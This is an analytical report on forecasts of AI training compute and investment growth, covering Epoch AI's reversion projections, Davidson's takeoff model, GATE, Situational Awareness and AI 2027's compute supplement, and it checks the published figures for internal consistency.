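The new measurement of the trend called for a new reversion date. According to Sevilla and colleagues, many analyses based on OpenAI's trend had overestimated the pace of growth by about a factor of two. In 2022, Tamay Besiroglu, Heim and Jaime Sevilla published a projection for Epoch AI that redid Carey's calculation with the 6-month doubling time. They considered three scenarios:

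| Scenario | Compute prices fall tenfold every | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts until about | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | almost none | 2030 | 75% |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 3 | 2034 | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | 2040 | 5% |

The fast trend lasts about 8, 12 or 18 years from 2022 in the bearish, middle and bullish scenarios respectively. Carey's $10 million starting cost and $200 billion ceiling reproduce these figures almost exactly. In the bearish scenario, compute grows by 0.60 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year and its price falls by 0.08, so costs rise by 0.52 OOMs a year. The ceiling is 4.3 OOMs above the starting cost, so costs reach it in 8.3 years. The same calculation gives 12.4 years for the middle scenario and 18.2 for the bullish one, including the extra years from specialised chips. The reversion dates therefore appear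 to depend on both a spending cap and a price forecast, although the projection gives neither in dollars.

The researchers used their best guesses for the weights. They spread each scenario over a range of dates and combined the three ranges into a single probability distribution. The weighted average of the central dates is 2031.

### From a reversion date to a compute path

The projection doesn't switch abruptly from one growth rate to the other. It blends them using a weighted geometric mean:

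**growth rate = (deep-learning rate)^w × (Moore's law rate)^(1 − w)**

The weight w starts at 1 in 2022, when growth is entirely at the deep-learning rate, and falls towards 0:

**w = exp(−(year − 2022)² ÷ (2 × (reversion date − 2022)²))**

The researchers estimated the deep-learning rate by fitting a line to the models since 2010. For the Moore's law rate, they took the geometric mean of the fitted pre-2010 rate and the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time. They averaged the two because the pre-2010 data are sparse and they thought Moore's law was better established than those data alone would suggest.

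They then simulated 10,000 paths. For each path, they resampled the models from both eras, refitted the growth rates and drew a random reversion date. The median path reaches about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (10^28.67) in 2030. Epoch AI's later *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* found that planned data-centre campuses could power runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by then, a range that includes this median.

The researchers compared these paths with Cotra's training requirements, leaving out algorithmic progress. The median path passes the lowest of the six anchors in August 2030 and the highest in May 2072. It passes the median requirement of 10^34.36 FLOP in August 2046, with a 95% interval from June 2039 to July 2060.

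Algorithmic progress would make these dates earlier. If the requirement halved every 2 years from 2020, as Cotra assumed for the medium-horizon anchor, the median path would meet it around 2038.

### Testing the projection

The published results give compute at intervals of 5 or 10 years, which is enough to work out the implied doubling times:

| Year | Median, log₁₀ FLOP | Published range | Implied doubling time since previous row |
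|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 25.90 | 25.33 to 26.14 | – |
| 2030 | 28.67 | 26.71 to 29.47 | 6.5 months |
| 2040 | 32.42 | 29.27 to 34.71 | 9.6 months |
| 2050 | 35.26 | 31.78 to 38.86 | 12.7 months |
| 2060 | 38.10 | 34.35 to 42.49 | 12.7 months |
| 2070 | 40.79 | 36.83 to 45.49 | 13.4 months |
| 2080 | 43.32 | 39.04 to 48.18 | 14.3 months |

On the median path, compute still doubles every 14 months in the 2070s, four decades after the average reversion date, and never returns to a 20-month doubling time.

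Part of the explanation is that the blend changes slowly. According to the text, w equals one half at the reversion date, but the printed formula gives exp(−1/2), or about 0.61. With doubling times of 6 and 20 months, the formula has compute still doubling every 9.6 months at that date, compared with every 11 months if w were one half. So the "reversion date" falls partway through the slowdown, and a path with a reversion date of 2030 doesn't slow to an 18-month doubling time until about 2040.

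But this can't explain the later rows. In the bullish scenario, which has the latest reversion date, the printed formula gives a doubling time of almost 20 months by 2075. The median path should be at least that slow, since the bullish scenario has a weight of only 5%.

The dates when each scenario would reach Cotra's median requirement show how much this matters. The calculation below starts from the published median for 2025 and adds up growth year by year, using doubling times of 6 and 20 months. It is done first with an abrupt switch between the two doubling times, then with the printed blend.

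| Reversion date | Weight | Requirement met, abrupt switch | Requirement met, printed blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 75% | 2060 | 2059 |
| 2034 | 20% | 2051 | 2050 |
| 2040 | 5% | 2039 | 2043 |

The scenario with three quarters of the weight reaches the requirement around 2060, but the published median is 2046. The spread of reversion dates within each scenario could explain some of the gap, though it probably doesn't explain 14-month doublings in the 2070s. It seems more likely that the code behind the results differs from the printed formulas.

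The printed equation for the paths can't be exactly what the researchers used either. It multiplies each year's growth rate by the number of years since 2022, so a later slowdown would also reduce the growth that had already happened. With a reversion date of 2030, the equation gives less than fourfold growth in compute over the 2030s, while the published results show more than 5,000-fold growth. It is therefore hard to argue that the 2046 date follows from the stated assumptions, although the figure for 2030 depends much less on how the slowdown works.

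### Spending and prices in a single trend

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla called their results projections of what 70 years of compute trends would imply if naively extended, not predictions of how much compute developers will probably use. They doubted the extension because Moore's law might break down in the coming decades, and once budgets could grow only as fast as the economy, compute might take much longer than 20 months to double.

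The bearish scenario uses slow price declines to work out when fast growth ends, then assumes much faster growth than those prices would allow. If prices fall tenfold every 12 years and budgets grow 3% a year with GDP, compute doubles about every 38 months, but the scenario has it doubling every 20 months after 2030. Using the 38-month rate instead would delay the date when compute reaches the median requirement from 2060 to the late 2080s.

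By contrast, the speed of the fast trend has little effect on the later dates. If the projection had used the 10-month doubling time of the very large models, as it arguably should have, costs would rise more slowly and the bearish budget would last about 15 years instead of 8. With an abrupt switch, compute would reach the median requirement only about four years later, because prices would have more time to fall before spending reached the same limit.

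Combining spending and prices in one line makes this trade-off easy to miss and, more seriously, puts no limit on spending. At Cotra's original prices, the run that meets the median requirement in August 2046 would cost about $140 trillion, or roughly three times US GDP at that date if GDP grows steadily at 3%. Even after Cotra's 2022 correction to the price of compute, it would cost almost a third of GDP. For it to cost a few hundred billion dollars, prices would have to fall about as fast as in the bullish scenario. The median path therefore far exceeds the $200 billion limit used to set its reversion date.

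Epoch AI's median path starts at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, about a fifth of Cotra's supply forecast for that year. By 2050 it is about 900 times higher than the 2 × 10³² FLOP implied by Cotra's original inputs, which include a spending cap.

A later essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, also argues for reversion but avoids part of this problem. It projects growth of 1.4× a year after funding stops rising, which is a doubling about every 25 months.

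Epoch AI later studied spending separately in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (January 2023), which projected that a training run would cost 1% of US GDP in 2032. That date was based on the growth in cost across all notable systems. The cost of the largest systems had risen only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which would delay the date to 2047. Epoch AI warned that a few extreme early systems, such as AlphaGo Zero, made growth among the largest systems look slower.

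The study's best guess was that the largest run would cost $380 million in 2025 and that the cost would then rise 0.2 OOMs a year, reaching the threshold in 2040 (90% interval 2033 to 2062). This forecast relied partly on the author's judgement that spending growth would slow. If price-performance kept improving at its historical rate of 0.12 OOMs a year, compute would double about every 11 months. Less than a year earlier, Epoch AI's projection had implied a doubling time of 6.5 months for 2025–2030. Assuming the same improvement in price-performance, the difference comes entirely from how fast developers increase their spending.

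## Two-stage investment growth in Davidson's takeoff model

The projections described so far set the growth of spending in advance. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, made it depend on how capable AI has become. Investment grows at one set of rates until governments, large technology companies and other major actors grasp AI's economic and strategic value, and at faster rates afterwards. This change, which Davidson calls "wake-up", happens in the model when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. "Readily" means organisations could profitably make the necessary changes to their work within a year.

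### The distance and the starting speed

The *Takeoff speeds report* begins by restating the biological anchors model as three growth rates. Spending on the largest run, compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double about every 2.5 years, a growth rate of 28% a year. Effective compute therefore grows 84%, or 0.36 OOMs, a year. Once spending reaches its cap, it grows only 3% a year, and growth in effective compute falls to 59%, or 0.26 OOMs, a year. These and the other growth rates below are instantaneous unless given as multiples, so a rate of 97% means multiplying by 2.6 each year.

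Davidson calls the increase in effective FLOP needed to go from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is that the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, which would take 11 years to cross at the first rate and 15 at the second.

Davidson arrived at 4 OOMs by weighing several loose estimates together. Extrapolated test scores suggested that OpenAI's GPT models would need 4 to 5 OOMs more compute to master some language benchmarks than others, and paid work is more varied than benchmarks. A comparison with human brains suggested a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 extra IQ points, so a model ten times larger might gain about 110 points, perhaps enough to go from performing few jobs to nearly all of them. Such a model would need about 100 times the training compute, which implies a gap of 2 OOMs.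 But if the first tasks need training on problems that take seconds, and the last need problems that take a month, the gap is more than 5 OOMs.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, comments by a reader who follows machine learning research closely, objects to this averaging because several of the estimates are lower bounds, so the largest should count most. For example, the game-playing system AlphaStar took about 4 OOMs more compute to train than a language model of similar size. If that difference adds to the spread among language tasks, the gap could exceed 8 OOMs.

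This argument has a limit. With a training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, a gap of 8 OOMs puts the 20% mark at 10²⁸ FLOP. Davidson thought the mark was probably higher, given how little AI could do in 2022, so a much wider gap would also need a higher requirement for full automation.

### Spending before wake-up

The largest known training run in 2022, for Google's language model PaLM, cost about $10 million. Davidson expected the largest run in 2030 to cost about $4 billion, a 400-fold rise in line with Cotra's projection. Spending would roughly double each year, a continuously compounded growth rate of 75%. World spending on suitable chips would rise only about fivefold, so the largest run's share of the world's chips would grow 80-fold.

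After 2030, the model holds the largest training run's share of the world's computing power constant until wake-up, so the largest run grows only as fast as the total. If spending on chips keeps rising at its 2020s pace, spending on the largest run grows about 20% a year.

Wake-up would therefore raise the growth of spending on the largest run to 97%, from 75% if it happens before 2030 or from about 20% if it happens in the 2030s. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, even a $4 billion run in 2030 falls just short of the effective compute needed to automate 1% of tasks, so the larger jump applies.

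### Spending after wake-up

Davidson argued that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output well before it could automate everything. Investment in AI was then only in the tens of billions. Once major actors recognised AI's economic potential, they would want more chips than manufacturers could produce, and production would become the limit.

The model therefore splits spending on the largest run into world spending on chips, which grows 22% a year after wake-up, and the share of the world's chips in that run, which grows 75%. The total is 97%. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares four rough guides to the first figure:

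| Evidence | Growth rate | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the chip industry | 6% in 2012–2020, 18% in 2018–2020 | Demand would be much higher after wake-up |
| Revenue of the chipmaker TSMC | 14% in 2011–2021, 29% in 2019–2021 | One company can take staff and sales from its rivals |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | Mostly 20–45% | Chips have a more complex supply chain, and ordinary factories can't switch to making them |
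| Time to build a chip factory (2–5 years) | 14–35% | Assumes the number of factories can double in the time it takes to build one |

Davidson gave little weight to industry revenue and turned the other three into ranges of 15–30%, 20–30% and 10–25%. Their midpoints average about 22%, which means doubling roughly every three years. A figure below 10% or above 40% would have surprised him.

The AI chip market was already growing about 30% a year, but Davidson discounted this growth because AI chips were probably displacing other chips instead of adding to total production. The model doesn't distinguish AI chips from other chips, which Davidson considered a weakness. Factories can increase AI chip output much faster than total output as long as they have other chips to displace.

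To estimate growth in the share of chips used by a single training run, Davidson started from OpenAI's 2018 trend, in which the compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold in six years, or 210% a year. He subtracted 30% for better chips and 30% for higher spending on chips. The remaining 150% implies that one run's share had grown tenfold every 18 months. Davidson expected slower growth after wake-up because it would be harder to engineer a single run spread over so many chips.

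The sources give different figures for how much slower the growth is. The report's detailed discussion concludes with a rate of tenfold every two years, or 110%, but the report's totals use 75%, which is tenfold every three years. The published summary describes a threefold rise each year but gives the rate as 72%, which is a doubling each year.

The largest training run's share of the world's computing power stops growing at about 10%. A run could reach this ceiling by using 30% of all chips for four months. After that, spending on the largest run grows 22% a year, in line with chip production. The model also limits world spending on chips to 10% of world output, so a single run can cost at most 1% of world output, about four times Cotra's cap. Most simulations reach full automation before spending gets that high.

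### Research spending and the combined rate

Wake-up also accelerates hardware research. Using data on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on this research produces 5.2 doublings of compute per dollar. Annual research spending was growing about 4–5%, and Davidson guessed that this would rise to 17% after wake-up. Research budgets at Nvidia and at ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, had recently grown at similar rates, and so had American defence research in the 1950s. If cumulative spending also grew 17%, compute per dollar would grow 88% and double about every nine months.

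If annual spending growth jumps from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending takes many years to grow at the new rate because it includes decades of past research. It is growing only 7.7% a year after four years and 10.5% after eight. Over the same eight years, growth in compute per dollar rises from 26% at wake-up to 40% and then 55%. Davidson thought this rise could be too slow, since companies might sharply increase research budgets all at once.

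For software, Davidson assumed that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. He halved the value implied by data on image classification, following Cotra's view that progress on advanced AI would be slower. In the model, research spending grows 20% a year before wake-up and 25% a year after it, so efficiency grows 31% a year after wake-up.

Adding these rates gives the growth of effective compute from human investment alone:

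| Component | Just after wake-up | After the share reaches its ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on chips | 22% | 22% |
| Share of chips in the largest run | 75% | 0% |
| Compute per dollar | 26% | about 40% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 31% | 31% |
| Total | 154% | 93% |
| OOMs per year | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Davidson rounds these totals to 0.7 and 0.4 OOMs a year. If the share has 1 OOM left to grow when takeoff begins, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs takes about 8 years.

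### Why earlier scaling slows takeoff

A developer can increase its share of the world's chips only up to the ceiling. Lohn of CSET estimated for the *Takeoff speeds report* that the world's chips could perform between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, depending on which types count. A tenth of that was 1,000 to 10,000 times the compute of the largest training run in 2022, which left room for the share to grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude. The 80-fold increase that Davidson expected by 2030 would take up about 2 of those orders of magnitude.

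That increase would help AI reach the 20% mark sooner, but the same chips can't provide another increase during takeoff. The rates in the table show how much this matters for a gap of 4 OOMs, without any help from AI in research:

| Room for the share to grow when takeoff begins | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| None | 10 years |
| 1 OOM | 7.5 years |
| 2 OOMs or more | 5.5 years |

Room to grow beyond 2 OOMs makes no difference here because takeoff ends before the share reaches its ceiling. If the share grew 110% a year instead of 75%, the last figure would be 5 years with 2 OOMs of room and 4.6 years with 3 OOMs.

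The effect can be much larger if the gap is small. Davidson imagined a company buying most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and making the largest training run 100 times bigger, which would cross a 2-OOM gap almost at once. Scaling up early would use up the room for such a jump, but Davidson didn't conclude that developers should do it. Bigger runs might also cause wake-up sooner, bringing advanced AI forward by years and leaving less time for safety research.

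### How automation feeds back into research

The model also lets AI contribute to the research that improves it. In a simplified version without bottlenecks, the total input to software research is

**research input = (human researchers)^(1 − f) × (effective compute running AI)^f**

where f is the fraction of research tasks that AI performs. When f is 0, only the number of human researchers matters. When f is 1, only AI does. As effective compute grows, developers can train AI to perform more tasks and run more copies of it, and both increase research input. More research then improves algorithms, which increases effective compute again.

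AI's contribution grows at the growth rate of effective compute multiplied by the share of tasks AI has automated, so automation has little effect at first. If effective compute grows 100% a year, AI adds 25 percentage points to the growth of software research input once it has automated 25% of tasks. This added growth equals Davidson's estimate for growth in human investment after wake-up. Hardware research reaches the same point at about the same level of automation, even though the model reserves 30% of its tasks for physical equipment. AI also affects spending by speeding up economic growth, but this effect becomes important only when AI has automated about 45% of tasks. These thresholds are somewhat higher in the full model because tasks that AI can't yet perform hold back the rest.

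To see how this changes growth over time, Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly sampled inputs. The median doubling times were:

| Time before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Compute per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
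| 1 year | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Almost all the acceleration in hardware and algorithms comes in the last five years. Davidson thought world output grew too fast in the model because it leaves out the time it takes to deploy AI.

### How much of the speed comes from investment

The simple calculation with human investment alone gives a takeoff of 8 years. The full model adds bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to build up a stock of new chips, and gives about 12 years without automation and 5 with it. The simulations have a median of 2.9 years, partly because they allow AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The simulations also exclude combinations of inputs that imply AI could already automate more than 1% of tasks in the economy or 5% of those in research, which lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

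Faster investment alone therefore doesn't produce a short takeoff in the full model. The 12-year figure is within the 11–15 years that the biological anchors rates give for the same gap. Automation accounts for most of the later reduction, although the two effects multiply. If investment doubles research input and automation doubles it again, the total rises fourfold.

Investment matters more in the fastest scenarios. In one set of reruns in the *Takeoff speeds report*, optimistic inputs give a takeoff of 0.9 years without automation and 0.4 years with it. Davidson attributes takeoffs of less than a year mostly to a small gap combined with plenty of room to increase the share of the world's chips used for one training run, and partly to substantial automation of AI research before takeoff.

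Investment has a smaller effect on the arrival date too. The median simulation reaches full automation in 2043, compared with 2053 for the biological anchors model with the same distribution of training requirements. Davidson attributed about 6 years of the typical shift to weaker AI systems speeding up progress and about 2 to faster growth in spending on the largest training run.

None of the seven most important inputs in Davidson's sensitivity analysis is a growth rate for investment. Davidson varied each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement affected takeoff speed most, followed by the gap, how much progress suffers when more researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research.

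The reviewer warned that changing one input at a time could be misleading, because an input's effect may depend on the values of the others. For example, how fast the share grows matters a great deal when the gap is small, but hardly at all when the share has no room left to grow. The reviewer suggested averaging each input's effect over many values of the others.

Growth in the median takeoff is about as fast as in the deep-learning era. Crossing 3.3 OOMs in 2.9 years means averaging about 1.1 OOMs a year. A 6-month doubling time for compute, combined with the 8-month halving time that Ho and colleagues later found for language models' compute requirements, gives 1.05 OOMs a year. Takeoff starts more slowly in Davidson's model because it assumes less algorithmic progress and because the largest training run already uses much of the share of chips it could. Automation then speeds up growth,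 which is fastest at the end, and this brings the average back up.

Davidson's own forecast also had a median of 3 years but a wider range than the simulations. He gave a 10% chance to a takeoff shorter than 0.3 years, to allow for sudden jumps in capability, and a 10% chance to one longer than 20 years, to allow for delays that the model leaves out.

### The report's figures and the interactive model

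Epoch AI built an interactive version of the model, with inputs and results that differ somewhat from those in Davidson's report. The accompanying page, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives medians of 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for takeoff, compared with 2043 and 2.9 years in Davidson's summary.

The growth rates above also aren't all direct inputs to the full model. For example, the 22% growth in world spending on chips assumes that the economy grows 3% a year. The model instead assumes that the share of world output spent on chips grows 19% a year and adds economic growth, which rises as AI automates more work. If the economy grows 10% a year during takeoff, spending on chips grows 29%. Entering 22% instead of 19% would count ordinary economic growth twice.

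Davidson's summary gives a takeoff of about 12 years without automation in the best-guess scenario, while an appendix to the report gives 14. Both give 5 years with automation, so the conclusion that automation matters more than investment holds either way.

### Objections to the model

To determine when wake-up happens, the model needs a training requirement for every level of automation, but users enter only the requirement for full automation and the size of the gap. According to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's forum post about the report, the model interpolates between the 20% and 100% marks. It assumes that going from 1% to 20% takes half as many OOMs as going from 20% to 100%.

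Suppose 20% automation requires 10³² FLOP and full automation requires 10³⁶, which puts the 1% mark at 10³⁰. If full automation instead requires 10³⁸ and the 20% mark stays the same, the gap between them widens from 4 to 6 orders of magnitude and the 1% mark falls to 10²⁹. The 6% mark, which triggers wake-up, also falls. Making the hardest tasks harder therefore brings investment forward and can even make 20% automation arrive sooner.

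Davidson acknowledged that the method was "pretty hacky". His own best guess was that the distance from 1% to 20% of tasks is at least as large as that from 20% to 100%. But in some scenarios, that would imply AI was already automating far more than 1% of tasks, which was inconsistent with its revenues. He thought the exact curve mattered less than the gap. This is a reasonable defence of the takeoff estimates, but a weaker one of the wake-up date, which depends directly on the curve below 20%.

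The reviewer also questioned how the model combines hardware and software, because it assumes that a better algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with scale. The reviewer calculated that this advantage becomes about 150 times larger as training runs grow from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP. If future algorithms behave similarly, the model underestimates progress at large scales.

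Another concern is that the model assumes AI starts contributing to research as soon as it is capable enough, whereas organisations need time to adopt new systems. The reviewer pointed out that growth can't keep accelerating if each improvement takes some minimum time to deploy. Davidson expected only short delays in AI research and chip production, which face less regulation and fewer distrustful customers than other industries. His final forecast still lengthened takeoff by about 30% to allow for such delays and for work the model omits, such as collecting data.

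The reviewer suggested testing the model by starting it in 2012 and comparing its predictions with what happened over the following decade. This would be a limited test, because Davidson estimated several inputs from data covering the same years. It also couldn't test wake-up, which hadn't happened yet.

The most important objection for compute forecasts is that Davidson assumed how much investment would accelerate. His model doesn't calculate whether a training run would be worth its cost to investors, or whether they would act before AI reached 6% automation. He listed this as a limitation. Revenue from AI products and impressive demonstrations could both attract investment, and he estimated their combined effect without modelling either.

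### Investment from expected returns in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates investment growth instead of assuming these rates. It models a single planner who divides the world's output between consumption, computing hardware, AI research and other capital to maximise the value of consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. Investment in AI can therefore rise without a separate wake-up, before AI automates much work, if the expected benefits are large enough.

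The planner can't expand computing power instantly, because rapid growth strains the supply chain and raises costs. If x is the amount of new computing power added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the formula in *GATE* implies that

**cost of one more unit ÷ ordinary cost = (1 + ax)^(χ − 1)**

where a and χ determine how quickly costs rise. *GATE* uses values of χ above 2, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. It also assumes that 30% of computing power wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

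The planner keeps adding computing power until another unit costs as much as it is worth. As an illustration, with a = 1 and χ = 3, the growth of the world's computing power depends on its value as follows:

| Value of one more unit ÷ ordinary cost | New computing power added per year | Growth rate after depreciation | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 50% of the stock | 20% | 1.2× |
| 4 | 100% | 70% | 2× |
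| 9 | 200% | 170% | 5.5× |

Davidson's rates just after wake-up imply that the world's computing power grows about 48% a year, with spending on chips growing 22% and compute per dollar 26%. In this example, *GATE*'s planner would choose that rate if another unit of computing power were worth about three times its ordinary cost. The numbers depend on a and χ, but the example shows how *GATE* derives growth from expected returns. As AI automates more work and output rises, the planner has more to invest, so economic growth can accelerate too.

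*GATE* uses Davidson's effective FLOP gap but starts it when AI begins to have a significant economic effect, rather than at 20% automation. Automation then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If it starts near zero, going from 20% to 100% covers four fifths of the gap. Davidson's 4 orders of magnitude would therefore correspond to about 5 in *GATE*, and entering 4 would make automation proceed faster than Davidson intended.

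*GATE* also lets AI make up for a smaller training run by using more compute per task. With one plausible setting, using 100 times as much compute per task is equivalent to ten times as much training. Davidson estimated that a similar trade-off would bring full automation forward by about 5 years, but it was turned off by default in the version of his model that the reviewer examined. The reviewer thought the case for including it was strong.

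The planner is also the main weakness of *GATE* as a forecast of investment. In the standard version, the planner is assumed to know how much compute full automation requires, and it counts every benefit to society as a return. Real investors are uncertain about the requirement and can't capture all the benefits of their research. *GATE* has optional settings for both problems, and using either would normally reduce investment. It doesn't model competition between companies, which could increase investment if each feared that a rival would reach full automation first.

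## Recent growth rates in Situational Awareness, AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Davidson's model and *GATE* are both meant to explain how fast investment will grow. Three later forecasts mostly extend recent growth and focus on the next few years. Over such a short period, advanced AI may arrive before compute growth slows, so the slowdown may have little effect on the forecast date.

### Situational Awareness

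Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. *Situational Awareness* puts the growth of training compute at about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, a doubling time of just over 7 months, and algorithmic progress at another 0.5 OOMs a year. Both rates come largely from Epoch AI's research. GPT-4 used roughly 3.5 to 4 OOMs more compute than GPT-2 had four years earlier, or nearly 1 OOM a year. Aschenbrenner considered the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 unusual, however, and extended the slower long-run trend. The algorithmic rate is close to the 0.45 OOMs a year that Ho and colleagues found for language models.

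The two rates add up to 1 OOM of effective compute a year, or about 5 OOMs between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner compared this with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and concluded that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher.

The essay also projects the size of the largest training cluster, the group of connected chips used to train a model. It measures this size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power.

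| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | about $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions of dollars | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

Computing power in this table grows tenfold every two years, the same 0.5 OOMs a year. The cost rises about 2,000-fold in eight years, or 0.41 OOMs a year, so higher spending accounts for about four fifths of the growth.

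Aschenbrenner therefore thought the pace couldn't continue far into the 2030s. A trillion-dollar cluster would cost more than 3% of US GDP, after which spending could grow only about as fast as the economy. Chips had also improved faster than Moore's law because designers specialised them for AI and used less precise arithmetic, and most of those gains can be made only once. He expected the easier algorithmic improvements to run out too. If the growth of the 2020s didn't produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), the wait could be much longer.

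Cotra used the same reasoning to cap spending, but the limit arrives about 12 years earlier here because spending grows about 2.6× a year instead of doubling every two years. The dollar figures aren't directly comparable, since a developer can use a cluster for several years and Cotra's figures cover the compute for one training run.

### The supply of chips in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading company automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when he and his co-authors began writing. He adds that they accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange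 for more detail.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement on the scenario's compute assumptions, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. It converted chips into H100-equivalents by their processing performance and excluded any chip less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100.

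The growth rate is the product of two others. Chip efficiency, meaning performance for a given area of silicon, improves 1.35× a year, and the area of AI chips that factories produce grows 1.65×. The supplement's yearly figures are slightly uneven because Dean adjusted them individually:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
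| Area produced, in H100-sized chips | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| H100-equivalents produced | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Stock at end of year | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

The efficiency rate is a historical trend from Epoch AI. Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to perform six times as many operations per second as the H100 with about 2.4 times the area, which is a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over three years, or 1.35× a year.

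Dean based the estimate of growth in AI chip production on the tightest limits in the supply chain. These were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory. Chip fabrication was less of a limit because AI chips used at most 3% of the output of the relevant TSMC production lines in 2023. Suppliers of packaging and memory had expanded capacity about 2.5× from 2023 to 2024 but planned growth of only about 1.6× a year afterwards. Dean expected them to beat those plans and double capacity each year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make, which gives production growth of about 1.65× a year.

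The forecast stock for 2027 includes almost every chip from earlier years. The 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 plus the production of the next four years come to about 105 million, only slightly more than the forecast. If 30% of computing power wore out or became obsolete each year, as *GATE* assumes, the 2027 stock would be about 86 million. The difference is small because more than half the stock would be less than a year old.

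Dean expected growth in chip production to slow after 2027, from 1.65× a year to about 1.25×, because AI chips would by then take up much of the available factory capacity. If efficiency kept improving at 1.35× a year, yearly production of computing power would grow 1.7×. Growth in the total stock of computing power would slow more gradually, because production in 2027 would already be large compared with the stock. The stock would grow about 2× in 2028, 1.85× in 2029 and 1.8× in 2030.

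### The leading company's compute

Dean also expected the leading company's share of the world's AI compute to grow about 1.5× a year, from 5% at the end of 2024 to as much as 20% at the end of 2027. Multiplied by the growth of the world's stock, this means the company's compute would grow 3.4× a year, or 0.53 OOMs. That is close to the 0.5 OOMs a year in *Situational Awareness*, but it covers the company's compute for all purposes, not just its largest cluster.

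The company's share of the world's AI compute can't keep rising at this rate for long. Growing 1.5× a year, it would go from 20% at the end of 2027 to 100% by the end of 2031. If the share stopped rising after 2027, the company's compute would soon grow by only about 0.25 OOMs a year, less than half its earlier rate.

Dean projected that the company's annual compute spending would rise from $6 billion in 2024 to $100 billion in 2027. Revenue would grow even faster, from $4 billion to $140 billion, as customers paid for AI agents that could replace remote workers. The forecast therefore depends on strong sales of AI products before the company automates its research.

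The supplement divides the leading company's compute as follows:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Average compute in use, H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 4 million | 15 million |

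The largest change is in compute for experiments, which rises from about 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to more than 5 million in late 2027, while compute for training rises only 30-fold. Dean reasoned that once AI systems do most of the research, the company will have plenty of researchers but too little compute to test their ideas. Running more AI systems would help less than giving the existing ones larger experiments, so the share of compute used to run them stays at 6%.

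Training compute in AI 2027 grows about 5× a year at first, from 10²⁷ FLOP for a run ending in May 2025 to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for one ending in March 2027. During the rest of 2027, the company adds another 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training in two stages, which doubles the total in nine months. Compute therefore grows more slowly during the period when AI capabilities improve fastest. Most of the progress in the scenario's last year comes from better algorithms.

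Dean considered the forecasts of chip supply and ownership relatively well informed and independent of the scenario. The division of compute was a best guess and depended heavily on AI research becoming automated on the scenario's timeline.

### How AI 2027 turned compute into dates

A separate timelines model estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder. This AI would match the company's best programmers while working 30 times as fast, and the company could run many copies. One version of the model extrapolated AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The data came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

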